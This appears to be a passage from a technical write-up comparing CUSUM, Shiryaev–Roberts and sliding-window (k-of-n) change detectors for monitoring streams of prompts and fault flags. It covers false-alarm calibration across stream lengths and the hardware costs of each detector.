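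Qian and colleagues also tried a CUSUM, which met both limits on the short validation streams but raised alarms on 99.1% of the test streams that switched between known sources. They explain that the short streams did not reproduce the score that a CUSUM accumulates over long ones. When they made the validation streams as long as the test streams, the CUSUM detected no new sources, and they dropped it from the comparison.

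This is consistent with the optimality result, which requires known distributions before and after the change. Here the distribution after the change was unknown, and the detector was supposed to ignore switches between two known sources. A likely mechanism is that the score's average step was not clearly negative on known sources. A score that drifts upwards on healthy data eventually passes any threshold, but 40 prompts may be too few to reveal the drift.

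SR-DKW had a milder form of the same problem. In another test, Qian and colleagues set the thresholds so that at most 0.5% of stationary validation streams triggered an alarm, then used the same thresholds for streams of different lengths.

| Length of stationary stream | Persist-3 | SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts | 0.05% | 0% |
| 200 prompts | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 prompts | 1.0% | 14.8% |

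A cumulative detector starts at 0 and may need hundreds of observations before a false alarm becomes likely, so short recordings understate its false-alarm rate. Persist-3 has a full history after 12 prompts, and from then on its false-alarm rate per prompt stays constant unless the source changes. A designer with only short recordings can therefore calibrate a window rule like Persist-3 more reliably than a cumulative detector.

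Bounded memory also makes the effect of old data predictable. Qian and colleagues fed Persist-3 pairs of streams that differed before a switch and were identical after it. In all 330 configurations, its decisions on the two streams agreed from the 12th prompt after the switch, while the cumulative detector's values still differed. SR-DKW still raised fewer false alarms than Persist-3 on switches between known sources in the main experiment. Qian and colleagues recommend SR-DKW where sensitivity matters most and Persist-3 where a decision must depend only on recent prompts.

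A CUSUM is less likely to fail in this way on TERMon's flags, because the healthy flag rate can be measured and is far below the 20% break-even rate. With steps of +4 and −1, the score falls by an average of nearly one point per healthy inference, and even a score of 13 returns to 0 after 13 clear inferences. When replaying the CUSUM on ordered traces, the designer should also check that the flag rate in each scene stays below break-even.

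Saving hardware is a weak reason to choose a window over a CUSUM. The prototype by Sateesan and Dushku stores three flags and uses none of the chip's multiplier blocks, but the +4/−1 CUSUM with a threshold of 14 needs only a small adder and four bits for its score. A seven-of-50 rule needs more storage than the CUSUM that slightly outperforms it. Multiplying ratios, as Shiryaev–Roberts does, would take more hardware.

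A k-of-n rule also runs without a value for p1, but its designer still has to assume one when choosing k and n. Its main practical advantage over a CUSUM is that an engineer can explain any alarm by listing the k flags that caused it, all from the last n inferences. If only severe faults matter, it detects them almost as quickly as a CUSUM. If slow drift matters too, a +19/−1 CUSUM can serve as the second, slower rule that triggers an inspection.
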